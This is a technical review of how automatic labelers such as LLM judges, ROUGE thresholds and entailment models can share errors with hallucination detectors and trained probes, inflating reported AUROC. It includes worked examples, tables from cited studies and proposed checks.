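A judge from an unrelated family should therefore share somewhat fewer errors with the answering model, but most of the overlap beyond chance remains. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation increased this agreement by about 5 points, more than sharing a company did. A better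 judge makes fewer errors, but a good answering model may share more of them.

The chance rates assume that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, which is rarely true, so some of the excess agreement may come from the questions instead of the models' shared training. The distinction matters little for labeling, because the judge can accept a plausible falsehood in either case. Errors in the answer key matter more, because two models that agree on an answer that a faulty key marks wrong may both be right.

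Kim and colleagues also used strong models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They understated the accuracy of stronger models. A judge with a reference answer wouldn't usually make these errors on the main answer, but could still make them on details that the reference doesn't cover.

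Two newer papers find the same overlap among judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies judges on datasets of human preferences and finds that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Treating each judge's vote as independent evidence produced a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a test that accounted for the correlation did not. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that the errors of decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, coincided with those of language models.

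That paper does not establish the cause of the overlap. Possible causes include shared training data, overly literal reading of the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters. Rater disagreement would make the overlap look larger than it is, because when a human label is wrong, several judges can agree on the right answer and be counted as making the same error.

### How rare the errors have to be

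Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, but they write that if one model is both the judge and part of the detector, its errors are likely to correlate with the detector's score and could inflate the detector's result. They consider this risk limited because judges make few errors.

Whether the errors are few enough depends on how common hallucinations are. The entailment example can be extended to other cases. Let h be the share of answers that are truly hallucinated and f the failure rate, with every failure again producing a top score and the label 1. A detector with no information then has

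measured AUROC = 0.5 + f / (2[h + f(1 − h)]).

| Failure rate | 50% hallucinated | 20% hallucinated | 10% hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A failure rate of 2% hardly matters when half the answers are hallucinated. If only a tenth are, a failure rate of 5% does as much harm as 20% did in the first example, because real hallucinations no longer outnumber correct answers mislabeled as hallucinations by much. The problem gets worse as models become more accurate if the failure rate stays the same.

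The argument is reasonable for the short answers that Santilli and colleagues studied, on which their judge made few errors. It is weaker for longer answers like those Valjakka and colleagues studied, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 15% and 11% of correct answers even with the factual-correctness prompt. The table shows an upper range for such rates, since real errors won't all fall on answers with top scores.

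Ilia and Aziz found that a judge's accuracy only roughly predicts how closely its ranking of the seven detectors matches the ranking under human labels. The match varied considerably even among labelers with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9 (with correct answers as the positive class). A low error rate limits how much shared errors can distort the results, but a judge with slightly more errors can still be the safer choice if its errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores.

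### The same source

A detector can also use the evidence that determines the right answer. This happens in Scientist QA, a dataset from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Each question asks the model to choose between two similar scientists, starting with a description that broadly fits both and ending with a fact that rules one out. A simple version asks whether Fermi or Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. Einstein's link to relativity is so strong that a model may choose him despite the "not".

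In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on this dataset. Their method removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between the two scientists changes. They compared it with other detectors and with MiniCheck, which received the scientists' full profiles as its source. The table gives the AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The last column covers answers for which a separate test had shown that the model knew the relevant facts.

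| Detector | Sees the profiles | All questions | Facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, both candidates compared | yes | 0.987 | 0.926 |
| MiniCheck, chosen candidate only | yes | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| Word removal | no | 0.794 | 0.910 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | no | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.528 | 0.518 |

MiniCheck does so well because comparing the candidates nearly repeats how the label was made. Most of the description fits both scientists, so a wrong choice can still get a high score when MiniCheck checks it on its own. Subtracting one candidate's support from the other's removes the effect of the facts they share and leaves the fact that determines the answer.

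The figure of 0.987 measures how well MiniCheck can apply evidence that settles the answer, while the figures for the detectors without profiles measure how much the model's own behavior reveals about its errors. Both are useful, but they shouldn't be ranked together. A company with reliable documents should probably check answers against them. Tong and colleagues agree that this is the better choice when such evidence is available, and they place the two kinds of detector in "different information-access regimes". A user who has no profiles can't tell from 0.987 what to expect. On three datasets without scientist profiles, the same contrastive version of MiniCheck scored 0.823, 0.526 and 0.506.

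Wrong labels don't inflate MiniCheck's result as long as the profiles are accurate. If a profile contained an error, the label and the detector would both repeat the error, and a true answer could count as a correctly detected hallucination. Scientist QA has no independent check, so the AUROC wouldn't reveal this.

A detector can also get information from the reference in less obvious ways. For TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues had the model choose between the reference answer and a fixed wrong answer, then used both in their word-removal method. Whenever the model chose wrongly, the unchosen answer was the reference. The method wasn't told which answer was correct, but a user with an open question has no such pair to give it.

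Tong and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the model's own answer. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was lower than the first version's by 0.069 for Llama, 0.021 for Mistral and 0.024 for Qwen, though it stayed between 0.885 and 0.943. These lower figures are the better guide to open questions. The drop doesn't prove that the first version exploited the reference, because a model's relative preference between two answers is also a legitimate sign of uncertainty.

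### The same statistic

A study can also be circular without a shared model if it defines a group of answers with one statistic and then tests a detector that uses nearly the same statistic. Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *The Detectability Gap* and try to correct for it. They asked whether errors that a model repeats are harder to detect than errors that change.

Four models answered each question three times. A question counted as hallucinated if none of the three answers contained an accepted name, and as correct otherwise. A hallucination was labeled a "Ghost" if at least two of the three answers matched and "Flickering" if all three differed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. The right answer was football, so this hallucination was a Ghost.

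The first detector measured disagreement among the same three answers. Its AUROC for separating Flickering hallucinations from correct cases was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the model and dataset. For separating Ghosts from correct cases, it was between 0.34 and 0.55. Within each combination of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46 lower for Ghosts than for Flickering hallucinations.

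Much of this gap follows from the definitions. Every Flickering case has three different answers, so it gets the highest possible disagreement score. No correct case can outrank it, and only those whose three answers also differ can tie. If both calculations use the same rule for matching answers, the Flickering AUROC is exactly

1 − (share of correct cases with three different answers)/2.

The highest reported AUROC, 0.963, would mean that about 7% of the correct cases had three different answers. The hallucinations affect this figure only through their membership in the group. Darshan and colleagues report correlations of −0.94 to −1.00 between the statistic that defines the groups and the detector's score, and they don't treat the raw gap as independent evidence.

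They then kept the groups fixed and changed the detector. One new detector measured differences between the words of the complete responses, and another measured distances between their embeddings. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the gap was 0.13 to 0.29 for the word-based detector and 0.08 to 0.26 for the embedding-based one, and every confidence interval excluded zero.

These replacements still measure variation among the same three samples, and responses with different answers usually differ in wording too. A stricter test was possible for LLaDA and Dream because they are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill in the words over many steps. The researchers trained a detector on features of a single run, such as when the answer's words became fixed and how confident the model was at that point. The table shows that the gap for LLaDA shrinks as the detector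 and the groups have less in common.

| Detector | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the three answers | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| Word differences between complete responses | 0.126 | 0.219 | 0.134 |
| Embedding distances between complete responses | 0.142 | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| Features of a single run | 0.106 | 0.123 | 0.092 |

The values in the last row are roughly a quarter of those in the first, but all three are statistically significant. For Dream, the gap was also positive on all three datasets but significant only on PopQA. Repeated errors therefore do seem harder to detect, at least in LLaDA, though the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures. Single-run detectors can still partly detect them, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghosts.

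Using separate samples to define the groups and to compute the scores gave mixed results. For 50 questions per dataset, the researchers repeatedly split 18 LLaDA samples in half. Measured by word differences, the average gap was 0.306 on TriviaQA, 0.135 on HotpotQA and 0.065 on PopQA. Measured by embeddings, it nearly disappeared on PopQA (0.019). Separate samples remove chance variation that the groups and scores would otherwise share, but a question that produces varied answers in one half will usually do so in the other. An appendix lists this test and the raw gap among "four independent operationalizations", which is too strong given the main text's description of the raw gap.

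In the same paper, entailment models affected both the groups and the labels. When the researchers regrouped the answers with a DeBERTa entailment model, 15% to 47% of the hallucinated cases changed groups. For LLaDA on PopQA, the share of Ghosts fell from 65% to 20%. They separately checked whether some of LLaDA's Ghosts were correct answers in unusual wording. They changed a label only if an embedding comparison and a DeBERTa entailment model both accepted the answer, which happened in 6 of 1,214 cases.

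An entailment model that often misses paraphrases would produce both results, so the six changes alone are weak evidence that the original labels were accurate. A more lenient word-based check is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on entailment and still finds at most 19 such cases.

### When sharing does no harm or lowers the score

A detector and a labeler that share a component don't necessarily make the same errors. In the first example, the entailment model failed on the same answers in both roles. If its failures as labeler were unrelated to its failures as detector, the useless detector's measured AUROC would be 0.50, its true value. If the labeler's ten errors fell only on correct answers without the top score, the measured AUROC would be 0.46, slightly below the true value.

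Sharing a language model with the labeler can also lower a detector's measured AUROC. When a model knows a subject well, it may add correct details that the reference lacks. If the same model then judges the answers with a strict reference-faithfulness prompt, it would reject many of the correct answers in which it had been most confident. These answers would have low detector scores but the label 1. It is unknown how common this is, but it means that the direction of the effect depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

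In Ilia and Aziz's results, some detector scores fell and others rose when automatic labels replaced human ones. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the best detector was the confidence that the model stated in words, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. Its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 under the automatic labelers that agreed well with people. Ilia and Aziz conclude that labeler errors distort the scores of informative detectors most. Random errors alone would produce some of this effect, because they shrink every detector's lead over chance by the same proportion, and better detectors have a larger lead to lose.

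Random errors can't explain their most extreme result. On TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an entropy score that ignores meaning had an AUROC of 0.67 under human labels, the lowest of the seven detectors. Under the labelers that agreed least with people, it averaged 0.96 and usually ranked first. Labelers of that quality include exact matching and BLEU with a high threshold, which share no model with the detector.

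## Detectors trained on a labeler's output

Semantic entropy and answer probability are fixed formulas, so a labeler's errors improve their measured performance only if the errors happen to agree with their scores. Training, by contrast, adjusts a detector's scores to match the labels, including the wrong ones. If the activations contain anything that predicts the labeler's errors, the detector can fit the labels better by using it. Testing on held-out answers doesn't expose this problem if the same labeler marked those answers too.

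### What a probe learns from wrong labels

Suppose again that a labeler rejects every long correct answer and labels all other answers correctly. Half of the answers are hallucinated, and half of the hallucinated answers and half of the correct ones are long. Suppose also that the model's activations show whether an answer is long and whether a sign of doubt is present. This sign occurs in 70% of hallucinated answers and 30% of correct ones, whatever their length.

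| Answer | Share labeled hallucinated | Share truly hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with the sign of doubt | 100% | 70% |
| Long, without it | 100% | 30% |
| Short, with the sign of doubt | 70% | 70% |
| Short, without it | 30% | 30% |

A probe that predicts the labeler's labels as well as possible gives each answer the score in the middle column. Its AUROC is 0.90 on held-out answers marked by the same labeler, but 0.55 when measured against correct labels. A probe trained on correct labels would give the scores in the last column. Its AUROC would be 0.70 against correct labels but 0.63 against the labeler's faulty ones, far below the worse probe's 0.90.

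Labeling errors are also less likely to be harmless when the detector is trained. With a fixed formula, the errors are harmless if they are unrelated to one number, the score. A probe on LLaMA-2-7B can use 4,096 numbers for each layer and token, and the errors have to be unrelated to everything those numbers encode.

### Training step by step

Santilli and colleagues trained simple probes of this kind. The steps are typical:

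1. A language model answers the training questions.
2. The labeler gives each answer a label y, either 0 or 1.
3. The researcher saves the model's activations, here the vector h for the last token of the answer.
4. A program fits the classifier. In logistic regression, the predicted probability of a hallucination is p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). The program adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the sum of −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) over all answers.
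5. The researcher chooses settings, such as which layer to read, by checking how well different versions predict the labels of further answers.
6. The finished probe scores held-out answers, and the researcher computes its AUROC from the labels of those answers.

Fitting, tuning and testing the probe all use the labeler's output, so whether an answer is true matters only to the extent that the labeler got it right. Testing on held-out answers shows whether the probe has merely memorized its training answers, but not whether it has learned the labeler's systematic errors, because those errors affect both the training and test labels.

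Papers on trained detectors often stress that the detector never sees the reference answer when it is used. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) makes this point and adds that the reference serves only to construct labels offline. A detector that can't copy from the reference could still learn from those labels which kinds of answer the labeler tends to reject.

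### The labels in early and recent papers

Kadavath and colleagues built the training set for P(IK) from the model's own answers, labeled by each task's correctness rule. Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) used hidden states to predict whether statements were true. Burns and colleagues tried to do without truth labels by using Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite values.

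The probes SAPLMA and Contrast-Consistent Search did not reliably distinguish true statements from false ones, according to evidence reviewed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025). SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences, and Contrast-Consistent Search identified sentences that contained a negation. A probe can therefore learn something other than truth even when no automatic labeler is involved.

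Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a language model's activations. The probes are trained without correctness labels, so they can't learn those labels' errors. But semantic entropy is itself a detector, and the probes will probably inherit its weaknesses, such as missing misconceptions that the model repeats across samples.

More recent papers mostly use similarity scores or judges. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* counts a test answer as true if its similarity to the reference exceeds 0.5 on BLEURT, a trained similarity metric. Some of its experiments instead use verdicts from the language model DeepSeek-V3. *HalluCounter* (2025) compared three language-model judges and string matching with human labels. The three judges matched the human labels about equally well, and the researchers chose the open model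 Qwen2.5-32B to label the whole training set, partly to save computation. The comparison gives some assurance about how many labels are wrong, but it doesn't show whether a detector could predict the errors, because that depends on which answers are mislabeled.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) used no human annotation. LLaMA-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, in which each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. The researchers used 10,500 answers for training and development and another 5,000 for testing, and gave each answer two labels.

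The first label comes from simple rules. It is 0 (not hallucinated) if the answer contains a reference answer or has an embedding similarity of at least 0.72 to one. For unanswerable questions, it is 0 if the answer contains a phrase such as "cannot determine". The second label comes from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which judges whether the passage fully supports the answer. The researchers trained their probes mainly on this label. They tested five probe designs, and the more complex, transformer-based ones did best.

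Salehmohamed and colleagues conclude that a model's activations can replace the external checks. Their held-out scores show that the activations help predict Mistral-7B's judgments of new SQuAD v2 answers, but not how often those judgments are correct. The more complex probes may have scored higher because they detected hallucinations better or because they reproduced Mistral-7B's judgments more closely. The probes could also easily pick up answer length. The program pads the activations of any answer shorter than 96 tokens with zeros, so the number of zeros reveals the length unless the probe ignores the padding.

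### Training on one labeler and testing on another

If a probe has learned patterns specific to one labeler, it should do worse when the test labels come from another. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on ROUGE-L labels and another on the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B, using the same kind of classifier and activations. They show the AUROCs only in a chart, but also report how each probe's scores correlate with different test labels. In the table, a positive correlation means that answers with higher hallucination scores are more often labeled hallucinated.

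| Compared with | Probe trained on ROUGE-L | Probe trained on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Language-model judge | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Answer length | 0.7 | 0.0 |

If the labels split the answers evenly, a correlation of r corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5 + r/√3. The ROUGE-trained probe would score about 0.79 against the labels it was trained on and 0.56 against the judge's labels. The judge-trained probe would score about 0.73 against the judge's labels and 0.56 against ROUGE-L. These figures are rough because the correlations are rounded and an uneven split would move each AUROC further from 0.5.

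Each probe does best with the labeler that trained it, so the two drops alone don't show which probe is better, but the other rows help. The judge-trained probe keeps most of its correlation under AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall, which agreed well with the human annotators and hardly depend on length. The ROUGE-trained probe also does well under BERTScore, but BERTScore, like the labeler that trained this probe, tends to reject long answers. A second labeler is a useful check only if its errors differ from the first's.

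The last row suggests that the ROUGE-trained probe learned to track answer length. Its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with both answer length and the length-dependent answer-probability score. Their correlation with the judge-trained probe's scores is only 0.1, although both probes read the same activations.

The paper's appendix defines the ROUGE labels by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.5, but its charts give F1 above 0.5. The charts are almost certainly right. Recall ignores extra words, so a probe trained on recall labels would be unlikely to track answer length, and its scores should not have a correlation of 0.0 with labels from stricter recall.

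*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) offers a less controlled comparison, using probes trained on math solutions written by Qwen3 models. One probe was trained on whether the final answer was correct. The other used the same label for correct solutions, but for failed ones the label was how often the model reached the right answer when restarted partway through.

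The researchers then took failed solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model and compared those that one step had made unrecoverable with those from which another attempt could still succeed. The first probe rated the unrecoverable solution as more likely to be correct in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. Both probes read the same layers, so probes can produce opposite rankings from the same activations. But these two differed in design and training schedule as well as in their labels, and Subhnil and colleagues say the labels alone can't explain the reversal.

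### When a detector can be better than its labels

The main argument for automatic labels is that nothing else is available at the scale training requires. Salehmohamed and colleagues labeled thousands of answers, while one of the larger human studies in this field, by Valjakka and colleagues, has 900. A trained detector can also be more accurate than its labels if the labels' errors are random. If each label flips with probability q, whatever the answer, then

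share labeled hallucinated = q + (1 − 2q) × share truly hallucinated

for any group of answers that look alike to the probe. With q = 0.15, a group that is always hallucinated gets the label 1 in 85% of cases, and a group that is always correct gets it in 15%. As long as q is below 0.5, the groups stay in the same order, and none crosses the 50% line. With enough answers, a probe could in principle learn to separate true from false answers perfectly, although 15% of its training labels are wrong. In the example with long answers, no such formula connects the two columns, and more data would only teach the probe to reject long answers more confidently.

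Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested different kinds of error with TRIVIA+, their collection of 3,224 answers based on source documents. The annotators' combined votes served as the clean labels, and the researchers made four noisy sets for training:

- **Judge.** A commercial language model labels each answer. It is right about 74.9% of the time.
- **Dissenting worker.** The labels of one or more randomly chosen annotators replace the final labels wherever they disagree, as if some annotators had been poorly trained.
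- **Dissenting label.** Individual dissenting votes, chosen at random, replace final labels, as if quality control had been weak.
- **Random flip.** Labels flip regardless of the answer.

The researchers set the noise level to 15% for the last three sets. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each set and tested it on clean labels. In a separate experiment, they trained it on clean labels and tested it on noisy ones. They also tested a few-shot judge, a language model with three example answers in its prompt.

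| Noisy labels | Mistral trained on them, clean test: F1 | The same: accuracy | Mistral trained on clean labels, noisy test: F1 | Few-shot judge, noisy test: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.663 | 72.7% | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| Judge | 0.643 | 70.1% | 0.708 | 0.929 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% | 0.664 | 0.682 |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% | 0.612 | 0.636 |
| Random flip | 0.631 | 73.2% | 0.620 | 0.613 |

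The training results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that noise which depends on the answer, unlike random noise, significantly harms detection. Random flips gave the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, and the results section reports no significant difference between the two types of noise. All four F1 scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, but that is up to a fifth of the model's advantage over a detector that marks every answer as hallucinated, which would have an F1 of about 0.52.

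The experiment may understate the harm done by systematic errors, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the clean test labels. If noisy training labels made Mistral mark too many answers as hallucinated, a higher threshold would partly correct the error, but a user without clean labels couldn't make that correction.

The Mistral model was also less accurate than the judge whose labels it was trained on. It was right on 70.1% of the answers, and the judge was right on 74.9%. Training on clean labels raised Mistral's accuracy only to 72.7%, so the model's own limits may have mattered more than the quality of the labels.

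The type of error makes a much clearer difference when the noisy labels are in the test set. The few-shot judge's F1 rises from 0.692 to 0.929 on the judge's labels, but drops to 0.613 when labels are flipped at random instead. The rise is unsurprising because the few-shot judge uses the prompt that produced the labels, with only the three examples added. Mistral's F1 also rises on the judge's labels, but its accuracy falls to 68.5%. The judge marks more answers as hallucinated than the annotators did, and a larger positive class tends to raise F1.

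In probe papers, the same noisy labeler usually supplies both the training and the test labels. Chen and colleagues don't report a case like this, so TRIVIA+ doesn't measure how much the arrangement inflates those papers' results. The evidence that systematic errors harm training is stronger for other kinds of text classification. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2022) in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with random errors but poorly with errors from automatic labeling rules. Methods for handling noisy labels did not always improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

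### Why resistance to random flips proves little

Some detectors use labels so lightly that random flips can hardly affect them. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, score an answer by how uncertain the model was about each token. They collect the token entropies of answers labeled correct and compute F(z), the share of those entropies that are no higher than z. The score for a new answer is

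CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

The labels affect only F. If hallucinated answers in the reference set shift the true value of F by at most 0.1 at any point, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 plus sampling error. F never decreases as the entropy rises, so an answer with both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another can't receive a lower score, whatever the labels. Wrong labels can reverse a ranking only when one answer has the higher mean and the other has the higher maximum.

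Villani and colleagues also tried a version that skips the labels and builds F from all the answers, and it performed about as well. Random label flips should therefore do little damage to their method. This is an advantage, but the result doesn't show whether a probe that learns thousands of weights from its labels would tolerate such flips too.

It also leaves the test labels unexamined. Longer answers have more tokens, so their maximum entropy tends to be higher. If the test labeler wrongly rejects long answers, those errors can make the maximum-entropy part of the score look more accurate than it is. Randomly flipping labels in the reference set would not reveal this, because random flips are unrelated to length.

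### Failures on new datasets

Trained detectors often fail on data unlike their training data. The study by Dubanowska and colleagues points to a cause other than the labels, which is that hallucination rates differ between tasks. They examined detectors on RAGTruth, which covers answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. Annotators had marked 86% of LLaMA-2-7B's data-to-text answers as hallucinated, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries.

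A rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and no others is therefore a fairly good detector on the whole dataset. The table compares this rule with two probes and with ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how much the model relies on the source and on its own memory. The last column gives results on SQuAD after training or tuning on RAGTruth. The rule scores 0.50 within any single task because it gives every answer there the same label.

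| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

ReDeEP and SAPLMA perform much better on the whole dataset than on any single task, probably because they partly detect which task an example comes from. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a simple probe could identify them from LLaMA's activations without error. Logistic regression retains some skill within each task, but almost none of it transfers to SQuAD.

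People labeled RAGTruth, so an automatic labeler could not have caused this. If the models make more errors on one of the tasks, the tasks will have different hallucination rates even when every label is correct. A probe trained on accurate labels may therefore still not learn what hallucinations have in common.

Datasets can contain other shortcuts. In HaluEval, a language model wrote the wrong answers on request. The Mistral model that Chen and colleagues trained reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally. It had probably learned to recognize the style of the requested errors. Shortcuts also exist in mathematics, where labels can be much more reliable. Subhnil and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 when predicting whether a solution was correct. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such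 as the number of sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

Good results on a new dataset can mislead as well. *The Illusion of Progress* found that the link between answer length and hallucination also appears across the tasks in HaluEval. A probe that has learned to reject long answers could therefore succeed on several datasets, especially if they are all labeled with ROUGE-L. Changing the questions tests whether the probe depends on one dataset, but a researcher has to change the labeler too to find out whether the probe depends on it.

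## Ways to test for and reduce circularity

A researcher can change which detector looks best by changing the labeler. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by picking the most favorable labeler for each detector. For six of their 14 detectors, the table gives the share of question-answering comparisons in which the detector finished in the top three.

| Detector | Top three, averaged over judges | Top three, most favorable labeler |
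|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |

Thirteen of the 14 detectors gained. Even answer length ranked in the top three more than half the time. Most of the figures are multiples of 1/16, but perplexity's 0.444 is not, so the two columns may not cover the same comparisons for every detector.

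Researchers can do much the same thing without meaning to if they try ROUGE-L at three thresholds and a judge with two prompts, then report whichever gives the clearest result. The simplest precaution is to choose the labeler, threshold and prompt before computing any AUROC, and to report every labeler tried.

### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges and prompts instead of one. They compute the detector's AUROC against each judge's labels and take the mean. This differs from averaging the labels first, as an invented example with four answers shows.

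| Answer | Detector score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mean of the three AUROCs is 0.75, while the majority labels give an AUROC of 1. The mean describes the result from a typical judge, including the effect of its errors. A majority vote can remove some of those errors before they affect the AUROC. Suppose three judges each mislabel a random 10% of the answers, independently, and half the answers are hallucinated. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.74 against each judge's labels, so the mean is also 0.74. The majority is wrong on only 2.8% of the answers, and the detector scores 0.78 against the majority labels.

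Averaging the AUROCs therefore makes the result less dependent on the choice of judge but doesn't bring it closer to the truth on average. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out in an appendix that if a judge's labels flip at random less than half the time, rounding their average recovers the true label. This supports averaging the labels instead, though the appendix doesn't draw that conclusion. Reporting the AUROC under each judge is still useful because it shows whether the detectors' ranking changes.

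With four judges, the standard deviation of the estimated AUROC falls to about half of what it is with one, and the benefit fades after about ten judge calls. The halving is not very informative, because the sampling method would produce it whatever the judges were like. The researchers made 14 judge calls for each answer, computed an AUROC from each set of labels, and then repeatedly drew some of those AUROCs at random, with replacement, and averaged them. The mean of four independent draws from a fixed pool always has half the standard deviation of a single draw.

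The procedure also can't reveal errors that all the judges in the pool share. Of the 16 judge configurations the researchers list, 11 use Llama 3 models, four use Qwen models and one uses DeepSeek. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also wrote many of the answers. If all the judges reject the same long correct answers, the average is just as wrong as any one of them, and the small spread makes it look more reliable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes prompt ensembling as a heuristic correction because it doesn't model the judges' error rates.

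Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest dropping questions on which the judges disagree. This removes some faulty reference answers, but it probably removes hard cases too, which would make every detector look better than it would be in use.

Averaging is cheap, at least. All the judge calls for their experiments cost about $40.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Researchers usually justify using a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but a raw percentage can make the judge look better than it is. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a test of 21 judges, 85% agreement on a set of chatbot conversations corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48.

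A judge that usually agrees with people can still be biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that agrees with people on a share r of the answers can misstate a model's accuracy by 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement, accuracy could look 10 points too low if the judge rejects correct answers in all the remaining cases, or 10 points too high if it accepts wrong answers in all of them. A judge that underrates one model and overrates another in this way can reverse their order even when their true accuracies differ by almost 20 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99% for each model to guarantee the correct order.

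The researchers used GPT-4's answers to the MMLU exam questions, 84% of which are correct, as the key for grading Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it with some wrong answers corrected. The corrected versions received lower grades, because a correction was marked as an error whenever GPT-4 had made the same mistake as Claude. Even with a reference answer, a judge can make similar errors on details that the reference doesn't cover. If the judge accepts a false detail that a detector flags, the detector's correct flag is counted as a false alarm.

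These results concern model accuracy, but the entailment example showed a similar effect on AUROC, where ten wrong labels in 100 raised a useless detector's AUROC to 0.67. In both cases the effect depends on which answers are mislabeled, and an agreement rate doesn't include that information.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about significance tests. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed with people almost perfectly. In one demonstration, hypothetical researchers combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and had two people rate a random subset, but still found a highly significant but false difference between two conditions.

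### Testing a human-checked sample

Labeler errors add noise but don't otherwise distort the ranking if they are unrelated to the detector's score among answers with the same true status. A researcher can check this directly with the procedure below, which follows from the condition but isn't an established protocol.

1. Draw answers at random and have people label them, using the criterion that suits the detector's purpose. The annotators shouldn't see the detector's scores or the automatic labels.
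2. Take the answers that people call correct, sort them by detector score and split them into thirds.
3. In each third, calculate the share that the labeler marked as hallucinated.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the answers that people call hallucinated, this time counting the ones that the labeler accepted.

The labels favor the detector if their error rate rises with the detector's score among correct answers or falls with it among hallucinated ones. The opposite patterns disadvantage the detector.

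With 150 correct answers in each third, error rates of 5% and 20% have a difference with a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95/150 + 0.20 × 0.80/150) ≈ 0.037.

The gap of 0.15 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates were 5% and 10%, the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors, and detecting it reliably would take about 430 answers in each third.

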